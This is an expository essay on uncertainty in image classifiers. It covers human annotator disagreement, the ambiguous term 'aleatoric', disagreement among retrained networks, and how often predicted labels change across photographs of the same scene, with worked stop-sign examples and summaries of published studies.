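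Their objection removes the guarantee but doesn't show that a particular network's scores are far from the posterior. A network that can't memorise every smudge has to treat similar smudges alike, which pulls its scores towards the frequencies. Calibration tests only partly check the result, because they average over images that share a score.

### Asking fifty people

A direct measurement of P(true label | image) would need many scenes that produced the same image, which real photographs don't provide. Researchers have instead shown the same image to many people. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known collection of such judgements, CIFAR-10H. It covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels square and show ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Each of 2,571 paid participants sorted 200 images,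 with no time limit. After removing 14 people who failed checks on obvious images, the team had 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image.

"Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust" argues that a single consensus label is a fair summary only if every other label has a probability of zero, and that the spread of human answers should be closer to the true probabilities. Eight types of network were trained both on the full spread and on single labels. Training on the full spread raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less similar photographs. It also made the networks much less confident when they were wrong. The votes therefore contain useful information, but they can improve training without being correct probabilities.

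Tao and colleagues used the same votes for calibration. They fitted a temperature for one network on half of the images and tested it on the other half, drawing each "true" label at random from the human votes. Fitting to majority-vote labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and an ECE of 4.29%. Fitting to the full spread of votes gave a temperature of 3.18 and an ECE of 1.51%, and fitting to one randomly chosen vote per image worked about as well. A score calibrated this way predicts how often a random annotator would agree with the network.

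In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), Singh and Pakrashi compared the human votes in CIFAR-10H with the predictions of eight networks trained on single labels. The annotators were unanimous on 35.7% of the images and the networks on 83.5%. Singh and Pakrashi are most worried by the 5,044 images on which people disagreed but the networks agreed, because a system that relied on agreement between networks would miss the ambiguity.

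However, unanimity among 51 people is a demanding standard. If each person had an independent 2% chance of accidentally mislabeling each image, all 51 would agree on only about 36% of the images (0.98⁵¹). Such mistakes can't explain all the disagreement, because it was concentrated on particular animals, such as cats and deer. But judged by the test labels, most of the networks were wrong on only 8 of those 5,044 images, so a split vote seldom meant that the label was in serious doubt.

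The spread of votes also depends on how researchers collect them. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) points out that the attention checks and other controls in CIFAR-10H were meant to reduce human error. Looser controls would have produced more disagreement about the same images.

### Relabelling ImageNet

Many ImageNet photographs have more than one correct label, which adds another difficulty. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 validation images. They kept the original label wherever a group of models all agreed with it, and sent the other 24,889 images to human raters. Five raters judged each proposed label, answering yes or no only if they were 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. The team ended up with 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and dropped the 3,163 images that had none. These labels record which objects are present,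 but they are not probabilities, because the last step turned all five answers into a single yes or no.

The project also showed that networks learn the habits of whoever made the labels. A photograph labelled "desktop computer" usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. Picking one of the correct labels at random would match the recorded label about 30% of the time, but two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the recorded label typically depended on the search query that had found the image. Cross-entropy training on such data teaches a network to estimate P(recorded label | image), which can differ from the probability that the object is in the image.

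Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators and relabelled the validation images again. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that 33.3% of the images needed several labels, and that 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet category. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), an earlier comparison of relabelling projects, had found that only 33% of the validation images had identical labels in every project that reviewed them. Much of the conflict came from different interpretations of the categories. For example, ImageNet has separate categories for "laptop" and "notebook", and being certain about the scene would not settle which one applies.

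### Why votes are not scenes

When 51 people label one photograph, the image and its scene stay the same, but the people differ in eyesight, knowledge, care and how they read the instructions. Even one person's labels can vary. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) describes an annotator who graded visibility in 232 camera frames and, three months later, changed 54% of the exact grades.

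People can disagree about a scene that someone else could identify with certainty. One ImageNet photograph was labeled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can hardly tell from a North American sidewinder. Volkov and colleagues identified the snake by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and changed the label to "sidewinder".

Like retrained networks, people can agree about an ambiguous image. If 51 ideal observers know that the smudge has a 60% chance of being a stop sign, and each gives the most likely label, all 51 will answer "stop sign". The votes would match the posterior if each observer instead answered "stop sign" with a probability of 60%, but nobody instructs annotators to do that. Answering this way also wouldn't help with the actors in *The Lord of the Rings*, because most annotators would presumably take them for children.

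### The word "aleatoric"

Many researchers would call the doubt about the smudge aleatoric. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the true probability of each label given the input. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities. A common measure of aleatoric uncertainty is entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely labels, 0.97 bits for a 60–40 split and 0 when the label is certain.

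The sign at the end of the road isn't random, and a map or a closer photograph could identify it. The uncertainty is therefore reducible in that sense, although the term "aleatoric" suggests otherwise and more training images of the same kind would leave the 60–40 split as it is. *JUCAL* notes more generally that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) similarly argues that what is reducible depends heavily on what counts as knowledge.

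Researchers also apply the term to different things. Tao and colleagues use it for genuine disagreement among annotators, while Tsuei and colleagues say that work on image classification has considered only camera noise under this heading. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, find four distinct quantities behind the word:

- the randomness in the training data
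- the randomness in the test data
- the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data
- the average uncertainty of a model's predictions over the parameter settings it considers plausible now

These can coincide, but in general they differ, partly because a model's beliefs need not match the process that produced the data.

Bickford Smith and colleagues would instead measure uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Suppose a needless stop has a loss of 1, running a stop sign has a loss of 100, and correct actions have no loss. If the probability of a stop sign is 60%, the best action is to stop, with an expected loss of 0.4. At 10%, stopping is still best, but its expected loss rises to 0.9. Entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.47 bits, so the 10% case is more uncertain by expected loss but less uncertain by entropy.

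*Subjective Risk Decomposition* keeps the word but specifies which resource would reduce the uncertainty. In its experiment, more data didn't remove the excess uncertainty of the narrowest networks, so it looked aleatoric, but using a wider network did remove it. The paper also summarises Sale and colleagues' defence of the traditional distinction, which holds that the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one modelling setup and epistemic in another. Both sides thus accept that calling uncertainty "irreducible" means little without specifying what is allowed to change.

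Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that whether more data reduces uncertainty depends on where the data come from. In Young's example, all the training data come from one situation, where each label is decided by a coin flip. In a second situation, a hidden fact determines the label. No amount of data from the first situation reveals that fact, but one observation from the second does. The smudge is similar, since a thousand more photographs from the same distance might leave the probability at 60%, while one from close up could settle the question.

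## Does disagreement between retrained models measure the same thing?

Researchers can keep the photograph fixed and vary the network, instead of asking which scene produced the photograph. They run the photograph through many versions of the classifier and treat the spread of answers as uncertainty.

*A survey of uncertainty in deep neural networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2023) lists the random starting weights and the random order of the training images among the reasons two runs almost never end with the same weights. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained one small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Accuracy barely changed, averaging 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Yet only 36.2% of the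 networks labelled one test image correctly, and 60.7% did so for another.

### Three ways to vary the network

A Bayesian neural network treats the weights as unknown. The engineer chooses a prior, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability before training. Bayes' rule then favours settings that make the training labels probable:

P(weights | training data) ∝ P(training labels | training images, weights) × P(weights)

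The prediction for a photograph is the average of the softmax values under all settings, weighted by these probabilities. Nobody can calculate that average exactly for a large network. In practice, a program draws T settings from an approximation to the distribution and takes their plain average:

P(label | image) ≈ (1/T) × Σ (softmax value of the label under setting t)

For a deep ensemble, the engineer instead trains perhaps five networks of the same design on the same images, each with a different seed, and averages their softmax values. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but notes that their advantage narrows once the individual networks are calibrated.

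Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Dropout sets a random selection of the network's intermediate values to zero at each training step, and engineers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each pass of the same photograph uses a different random selection, called a mask, and can give a different output. The engineer then averages the outputs of many passes.

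A bootstrap ensemble varies the training data by training each network on a new set drawn with replacement from the original images, so some images appear several times and others not at all. "95%" therefore refers to a different population of networks under each retraining method.

| Method | What varies | What "95% answer 'stop sign'" counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural network | Weights | Weight settings, weighted by their probability given one training set and one prior |
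| Deep ensemble | Random seed | Training runs on the same images |
| Bootstrap ensemble | Training set, usually with the seed | Training runs on resampled images |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Dropout mask | Partly switched-off versions of one trained network |

Some ensembles vary both the seed and the training data. The 20 networks in each of Tsuei and colleagues' ensembles had different seeds, and each left out a random 5% of the training data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) separated the two effects by training a deep ensemble on each of several reweighted copies of a training set. Seeds accounted for more of the disagreement than the data did, which helps explain why deep ensembles work well without changing the data. But reweighting only reuses the original images, so it can't show what a network would have learned from signs that nobody photographed.

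Once a carmaker installs one network, that network always gives the same answer to the photograph. If 95% of training runs would answer "stop sign", that figure describes the training procedure, and running the installed network once shows whether it gives that answer too. The figure can still be useful, because if half of the other runs give a different label, the installed network's answer depends partly on its seed. Installing the whole ensemble wouldn't make the output random either, since the average of five fixed networks is also deterministic.

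### Splitting the total uncertainty

Averaging hides whether the networks disagree. Suppose two pairs of networks must choose between "stop sign" and "no entry". The table shows their softmax values for "stop sign", with entropy in bits.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0** |
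| Pair B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | **0.53** |

The last column is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

The mutual information measures how much uncertainty about the label would disappear, on average, if we learned which network to believe. Learning this would change nothing in pair A, but in pair B it would move the probability from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1. Researchers usually call the entropy of the averaged prediction the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual predictions its aleatoric part, and the mutual information its epistemic part.

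Jain and Bates prove that the mutual information shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples under standard assumptions, one of which is that the network can represent the true probabilities. More data of the same kind would therefore bring pair B closer to agreement, but it would not help pair A if 0.5 is the true probability.

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, question whether total uncertainty is the sum of two such parts. The aleatoric part is computed from the networks' probabilities, which can be wrong when the networks have learned too little. If two networks both give the wrong label a probability of 0.99, the total uncertainty is only 0.08 bits and the mutual information is zero.

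The spread between networks also omits any uncertainty they share. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) reports a test in which five networks predicted a number rather than a label. Intervals based only on the spread of their predictions should have contained 80% of the true values, but contained 20%.

### Disagreement and test error

Disagreement can nevertheless show roughly how often networks are wrong, even without labels for the test images. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks and measured how often the two gave different labels to the same new image. Networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images were wrong 34% of the time on average. With that error rate, a pair could disagree on anywhere from 0% of images, if the two made identical mistakes, to 68%, if they never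 failed on the same image. The average disagreement rate was close to 34%.

| What differed between the runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, if the runs' votes meet the classwise calibration condition, with vote shares in place of softmax values. Take a group of images that 70% of runs label "stop sign", so that 70% of them show stop signs. With only two possible labels, the calculation for that group is short:

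- Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.
- A random network is wrong about 30% of the time on the stop signs, which are 70% of the images, and 70% of the time on the others. Its error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

At every vote share q, both rates are 2q(1 − q), so they also match over the whole population.

The equality between disagreement and error rate doesn't hold for individual images. In this group, the models disagree 42% of the time on every image, but their error rate is 30% on the stop signs and 70% on the others. Calibration also requires unanimous votes to always be right, so it fails if every retrained model gives a sign the same wrong label.

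Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular, because an engineer needs labels to check that the votes are calibrated and could use those labels to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but think calibration may be a safe assumption on familiar data. Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks and found that calibration worsened as disagreement increased, even on CIFAR-10. Calibration was worse overall on a shifted set that included shrunken ImageNet pictures. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration argument doesn't explain.

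They also point out that the disagreement rate reflects total uncertainty rather than its epistemic part. If someone twice picks a network at random from pair A and draws a label according to its softmax values, the two labels will differ half the time. The same is true for pair B.

Results under distribution shift are mixed. Jiang and colleagues used photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories, training networks on one style and testing them on the others. For pretrained networks, the equality held approximately, except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

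*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on 29 shifted datasets. The method uses agreement between models to predict which of them will be most accurate. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy exceeded 0.7 on 20 of the datasets. It reached 0.996 on a newly collected version of ImageNet, but was −0.64 on tissue images from different hospitals and −0.53 on a difficult subgroup of chest X-rays, where the models ranked higher by the method tended to be less accurate. Even a perfect rank correlation would show only that the method ordered the models correctly, and its estimates of their error rates could still be far off.

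### Which signs does a new seed get wrong?

Jordan uses the same calibration condition to predict how much test accuracy varies between runs. With two labels and a vote share of q, the variance of a network's success on an image is q(1 − q), half the disagreement rate. Since disagreement equals error on average, the average variance per image is half the error rate. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of accuracy on a test set of n images is about

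error rate / 2n

An error rate of 5% on 10,000 images gives a standard deviation of √(0.05/20,000), or 0.16 percentage points. The formula closely matched the variation in 511 two-label versions of CIFAR-10. Independence was also a good approximation. If it held exactly for the two images mentioned earlier, 21.97% of networks would label both correctly, and 21.83% did.

A seed that does well on one set of images therefore has almost no advantage on another. When Jordan split the test set in half, the best quarter of runs on one half were 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the other. Jordan estimates that accuracy on the whole population of images varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. A carmaker choosing between seeds would get almost the same overall error rate from each, but each would misread a partly different set of signs.

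This holds when training is stable and the images are familiar. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches, so the choice of seed matters more when images differ from the training data.

### Can a change in weights stand in for a change in the scene?

So far the photograph has stayed fixed, but a passing car sees the sign from many positions. The first layer of a network multiplies pixel values by weights and adds the products, so changing either changes the sum. Tsuei and colleagues argue that any change to the image is equivalent to some change in the first-layer weights. This suggests that ensembles and dropout might imitate other images of the same scene.

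For example, take an image with two pixels, (2, 1), and a unit in the first layer with weights (3, 1). The sum is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. Raising the first pixel to 3 makes it 10. Keeping the original image and changing the weights to (4.2, 1.6) also gives 10, and if this works for every unit, the later layers can't distinguish the two changes. In general, for any image that isn't all zeros, a suitable weight change is

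Δw = (w · Δx) x / (x · x)

where x is the image, Δx the change to it, w the unit's weights and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

The required weight change depends on the image. For another image, (0, 2), raising the first pixel by 1 adds 3 to the sum, but the weight change above adds only 1.2.

The formula also assumes a separate weight for every pixel. The networks that Tsuei and colleagues used are convolutional, so their first layer applies the same small filters across the whole picture. ResNet-50 has 9,408 weights in that layer, while its usual input has 150,528 pixel values. Changing the filters generally can't reproduce the effect of a branch across one corner of the sign, because the change affects the rest of the picture too.

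Even if every image change has a matching weight change, the two need not be equally common. Suppose a branch changes the predicted label in 20% of the images of this sign. The share of retraining seeds that change the label of the original photograph could be quite different. Making weight changes as common as the matching image changes would require already knowing how the scene varies, and retraining alters every layer for unrelated reasons. Weight noise may therefore approximate same-scene variation, but it doesn't have to, and in Tsuei and colleagues' tests neither ensembles nor dropout matched that variation particularly well.

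### Agreement on unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement between retrained networks reveals an unfamiliar input only if the networks happen to respond to it differently. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that an ensemble never explicitly compares an input with the training data. The networks may therefore agree on an input unlike that data, although engineers often hope they will disagree.

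Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested this on artificial data with known true probabilities. Each data point lay on a plane and belonged to one of two classes. Most training points were within 30 units of the centre, and the unfamiliar test points were 700 to 1,000 units away. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout gave one class a probability of about 1 with almost no spread, apart from one noisy ensemble result. The networks agreed on the right class in one dataset but on the wrong class in the other, where the formulas that generated the data make the opposite class almost certain at that distance.

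The likely cause is the rectified linear unit, a common component that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from these units becomes a linear function of its input far enough out in any direction, and the gap between its logits usually keeps growing with distance. If the gap grows by 0.1 per unit of distance in one network and 0.3 in another, their scores at 10 units are 0.73 and 0.95. At 100 units both scores exceed 0.9999, so the networks barely disagree.

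Photographs can't be arbitrarily far from the training data in this way, because pixel values have a maximum. Tests on images are more favourable to ensembles. In *probly* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, deep ensembles were clearly better than a single network at detecting images from collections very different from the training data, such as close-ups of textures.

That advantage may depend on the amount of training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that as data accumulate, a Bayesian network's distribution over weights narrows towards a single setting, so the plausible networks agree even about unfamiliar images that resemble none of the new data. In its experiment, detection worsened with more training data until it was close to a single network's. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*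 (2026) found a similar problem in networks for data arranged as linked points. Separately trained networks made nearly the same predictions even under shifts that increased their errors. The paper notes that this differs sharply from the behaviour of more familiar kinds of network.

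## How often does the answer change between images of the same scene?

A car approaching the junction photographs the stop sign dozens of times, and the label can change from one photograph to the next. The Wellington Posterior describes how the label varies across the photographs of the scene that the camera could have taken but didn't. Tsuei and colleagues named it after the Duke of Wellington, who remarked that strategy requires guessing what is on the other side of the hill.

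### From a scene to a distribution of labels

Tsuei and colleagues write an image as

x = h(g, S) + n

S is the scene and g stands for the nuisance conditions. The function h turns the two into an image, much as a graphics program would, and n is random noise from the sensor. To estimate the Wellington Posterior, one keeps S fixed, draws T sets of conditions from a chosen distribution, classifies the T images and counts the labels:

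P(predicted label = k | S) ≈ (number of images labelled k) / T

The published formula has a misprint, "arg min" in place of "arg max". Taken literally, it would count the label with the lowest output value instead of the highest.

The result depends on the distribution of g, since photographs taken at noon will vary less than a set that includes dusk and rain. It also requires several images of one scene. Researchers had these for the measurements below, but a car with only one photograph would have to predict the others.

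### What belongs to the scene?

Tsuei and colleagues separate S from g by asking whether something would still exist without the labelled object. A cat's pose, colour and shape would not, so they belong to the scene, and the paper calls differences in them intrinsic variability. Daylight would exist without the cat, so it is a nuisance condition, even if cats appear more often indoors. By the same test, a stop sign's faded paint belongs to the scene, while rain and the car's position are nuisance conditions.

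Some changes are hard to classify. Turning a sign 30 degrees on its post changes its pose, and driving 30 degrees around it changes the viewpoint, but both produce nearly the same picture of the sign. If a cat turns its head halfway through a video, its pose changes, so the later frames strictly show a different scene, although researchers usually count the whole video as one scene. Glare depends on both the sign's reflective surface and the headlights shining on it.

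A sticker on the sign counts as a nuisance condition, like a branch in front of it, because the sticker would exist without the sign. A branch may stop blocking the view as the car moves, but the sticker appears in every photograph of this sign, so taking more photographs won't show an engineer how much the classifier's label depends on the sticker.

### Four measures of variation

Suppose the car takes 20 photographs of the sign, and the classifier labels 17 of them "stop sign" and 3 "give way". Tsuei and colleagues propose four measures of the variation:

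- **Percent non-mode** is the share of images that don't receive the scene's most common label. Here it is 3/20, or 15%, so same-scene agreement is 85%.
- **Scene entropy** is the entropy of the label counts. Here it is −0.85 log₂(0.85) − 0.15 log₂(0.15), or about 0.61 bits.
- **Softmax spread** treats each image's softmax values as an arrow. It is the standard deviation of the angles between these arrows and their average.
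- **Logit spread** is the overall size of the logits' covariance matrix, a table of how much each logit varies and how the logits vary together. One squares every entry, adds the squares and takes the square root.

Percent non-mode and entropy use only the labels. If the three odd photographs had received three different labels, percent non-mode would still be 15%, but entropy would rise to 0.85 bits. The other two measures can also detect a score that varies between 0.95 and 0.55 while the label stays the same.

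Both measures can mislead, however. Logit spread increases if every logit rises by the same amount in some images, although this doesn't change the softmax values. Softmax spread can be zero when the images are split evenly between two labels. If half the images have softmax values of (0.9, 0.1) and half have (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5). Every softmax vector makes the same angle with that average, so the standard deviation of the angles is zero.

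Percent non-mode is the easiest to interpret, but 20 images give only a rough estimate of it. If the true rate is 15% and the images are independent, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so they give even less information.

### Agreement is not correctness

None of the four measures uses the true label. If the classifier gives all 20 photographs the same wrong label, percent non-mode and entropy are both zero. Scene-specific accuracy, the fraction of the scene's images that the classifier labels correctly, is also zero.

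With 85% agreement, scene-specific accuracy is 85% if the most common label is right and at most 15% if it is wrong. At 100% agreement, accuracy is either 100% or 0%, so full agreement doesn't rule out errors. Disagreement proves that some labels are wrong, because a sign has only one correct type. If 17 photographs receive one label and 3 another, at least 3 labels are wrong.

Tsuei and colleagues' notation can obscure this difference because they use k both for the scene's true label and for whichever label they are counting. When k is the true label, their formula gives scene-specific accuracy, but their four measures can be calculated without knowing the true label.

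In *Consistent Yet Wrong*, Bhat and Yamasaki (2026) tested vision-language models on distances instead of labels. They asked how far apart two objects were, showing two to ten views of each pair. The true distance was the same in every view, and the models often gave consistent answers that were wrong. SpatialRGPT, a model designed for spatial questions, was off by 7.5 metres on average, compared with 4.6 metres for a method based on a depth-estimation network. Some models relied on a small set of distances, which can make answers consistent without making them accurate.

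The method in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) tries to make a model's answers more stable by restoring the original answer when a mild change in exposure, blur or compression has altered it. If the original answer was wrong and the new one right, this increases agreement but reduces accuracy.

### Variation across video frames

Tsuei and colleagues measured variation between images of the same scene in two video collections. In ImageNetVid-Robust, each scene has about 21 very similar frames, and many scenes show animals or vehicles. In Objectron, someone moves a phone around a still object, such as a chair or a shoe, and the team used 20 evenly spaced frames from each video. They also made two small sets with more varied camera positions, one of real photographs and one of computer-rendered images.

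| Images | Scenes | Images per scene | Average percent non-mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetVid-Robust | 889 | about 21 | 9.3% |
| Objectron | 500 | 20 | 3.2% |
| MiniObjectron (real photographs) | 18 | 20 | 22.7% |
| SyntheticObjectron (computer-drawn) | 18 | 468 | 29.1% |

In the two video collections, most scenes received the same label in nearly every frame, but the labels for a minority of scenes varied a lot. An average of 3.2% therefore doesn't mean that every object has about a 3% chance of a different label.

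The higher figures for the small sets suggest that short videos understate the variation. Tsuei and colleagues say that evenly spaced frames from a short clip aren't a fair sample of the images a scene could produce. But they had trained the network on Objectron videos, so part of the increase may be due to images that differ from the training data, especially in the computer-drawn set. Eighteen objects is also a small sample.

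Average accuracy was almost the same for one frame per scene as for all frames, so it did not show how much the answers varied within a scene. On ImageNetVid-Robust, it was 72.1% for the middle frame of each scene and 71.9% for all frames. On Objectron, it was 96.9% and 96.1%. The paper's appendix labels these numbers as errors, but they are clearly accuracies, since the main text reports similar values as accuracy.

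The classifier also often repeated the same wrong label within a scene. It was wrong on about 28.1% of the ImageNetVid-Robust frames, but only 9.3% of frames differed from their scene's most common label. Even if all of those were errors, another 18.8% of frames were wrong and matched the most common label. Checking only for disagreement would therefore have missed at least about two thirds of the errors.

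Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, built ImageNetVid-Robust to test whether classifiers stay correct over short periods. They chose a middle frame from each video and up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds in each direction. Four trained annotators removed any frame that looked noticeably different from the middle one, for example because of movement or blur. A classifier was counted as correct on a scene only if it classified every remaining frame correctly.

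A standard ImageNet classifier was right on 67.5% of the middle frames but passed on 52.5% of the scenes. It mislabelled at least one frame in more than a fifth of the scenes whose middle frame it had labelled correctly. A larger network fine-tuned on video frames fell from 84.8% to 70.2%. On a second collection of videos, the best result fell from 92.9% to 84.7%. Training on images with added noise, blur or compression did not reduce the drop.

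This test is stricter than percent non-mode. One wrong frame out of 21 makes a scene fail, but it raises that scene's non-mode rate by only 4.8 percentage points. Switching between two wrong labels, however, raises the non-mode rate but doesn't affect the gap between middle-frame accuracy and the pass rate.

The classifiers in that test are old, but label flicker remains a practical problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes it in a traffic-sign recogniser under real driving conditions. The system combines the labels from the last five frames of each sign and locks the result once it is confident and consistent enough. Locking suppresses the flicker, but it can also keep a wrong label that had high confidence.

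Measuring flicker also requires confirming that two images show the same object. In *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026), a network labelled every pixel in video from a moving drone. On average, 30.25% of the labels at fixed pixel positions changed between consecutive sampled frames. Correcting for the camera's movement, by matching each pixel to the same point on the ground, lowered the figure to 26.24%, because some of the apparent flicker had come from comparing different places.

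### How accuracy can stay level while labels change

*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a classifier's answers to an original image and an altered version of it, and sorts each pair into one of five states. The example below uses 1,000 hypothetical signs, each photographed at noon and again at dusk.

| State | Noon | Dusk | Signs |
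|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness | right | right | 800 |
| Harmful flip | right | wrong | 70 |
| Correction | wrong | right | 60 |
| Changed error | wrong | wrong, with a different label | 20 |
| Persistent error | wrong | wrong, with the same label | 50 |

The label changes for 150 signs, or 15%, but accuracy falls only from 87% to 86% because the 60 corrections offset most of the 70 harmful flips. The 50 persistent errors affect neither the change in accuracy nor the share of labels that change.

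In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a screen in a dark room, photographed the same pictures with each phone and ran one fixed network on the photographs. Accuracy ranged only from 59% to 64% across the phones, but for 14–17% of the pictures, the network was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on another's. More phones would tend to raise that share, since each adds another chance of a different answer.

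Changing only the file compression had a similar effect. When Cidon and colleagues saved the same raw photographs at three JPEG quality levels, accuracy was 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%, but 7.6% of the photographs were labelled correctly at one level and incorrectly at another. Most photographs with unstable answers had low confidence scores, but a noticeable minority had a very high score on one phone and a low score on another.

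### Moving the picture by one pixel

A small turn of the camera shifts the picture sideways. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested the effect of a one-pixel shift on six pretrained networks, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. When they placed a shrunken picture on a larger background and moved it by one pixel, the predicted label changed in up to about 30% of cases.

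The shrunken pictures were unlike the networks' training images, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to ordinary photographs. In a more realistic test, the researchers cut a square out of the original picture and then moved the square by one pixel. The label changed in about 5–14% of cases for the three network designs in their main comparison.

Small shifts can change the answer because many convolutional networks discard positions between layers to save computation. Suppose a unit responds only when the corner of a sign is exactly at its centre, and the next layer keeps only the responses at even-numbered positions. The response is kept when the corner is at position 10 but lost if the corner moves to position 11. One of the networks kept only one position in 60 in each direction by its last layers, so Azulay and Weiss expected exact stability for only 1 in 3,600 possible shifts.

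In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the realistic test with newer networks, trying both a random one-pixel shift and the worst one-pixel shift for each picture. They counted changes of label separately from changes of nearest neighbour. A picture's nearest neighbour was the one, out of 1,300 other pictures from the same category, whose internal summary in the network was most similar.

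| Network | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift | Neighbour changes, random shift | Neighbour changes, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 34.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The paper's abstract reports significant changes for about 40% of images in leading models, but this figure refers to changes in nearest neighbours under the worst shift. These changes don't show that the classifier would choose another category, because every candidate neighbour comes from the same category. For a system that uses only the label, the relevant figure for DINOv2 is 2.4%, under a random shift. Neighbour changes matter more to a system that uses the internal summary for another task, such as searching for similar pictures.

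Shifman and Weiss also tested a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every possible smaller crop of the picture, and the network classifies the crop with the highest score. When the picture shifts slightly, the highest-scoring crop usually stays the same, so the network receives identical pixels. For DINOv2, this reduced the rate of label changes from 2.4% to 0.5%, but it also lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) changes the network's design instead. Under the worst realistic shifts, its network was more accurate than several standard vision transformers.

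Vision-language models are also sensitive to small shifts. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports tests of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 560 pictures with questions. When the pictures were shifted, 7–8% of the answers changed, and 17–19% of the pictures had at least one changed answer. The shifts may not have caused all of these changes, since GPT-4o's answers can vary even when the picture and question stay the same. Both models are several generations old.

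In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), at least one of the alterations tested changed the answer for 37.6% of pictures. This figure is hard to compare with the others because it grows with the number of alterations tested. If each of ten alterations had an independent 4% chance of changing the answer, about a third of the pictures would have at least one change. The alterations also included text written over the picture, which had the largest effect but wouldn't result from a change of camera position.

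### Looking from another angle

As a car passes a sign, the viewing angle changes far more than a one-pixel shift can represent. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how such changes affect nine foundation models, networks trained on large general collections and then reused for many tasks. One of their two datasets shows household objects at 5-degree intervals all the way round, and the other consists of real videos filmed around objects.

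They measured the models' internal summaries instead of their labels. A view's instability score is the average distance between its summary and those of neighbouring views. They counted a view as unstable if its score was above the 97th percentile, so about 3% of views were unstable by definition. That percentage doesn't show how often a model's answer changes.

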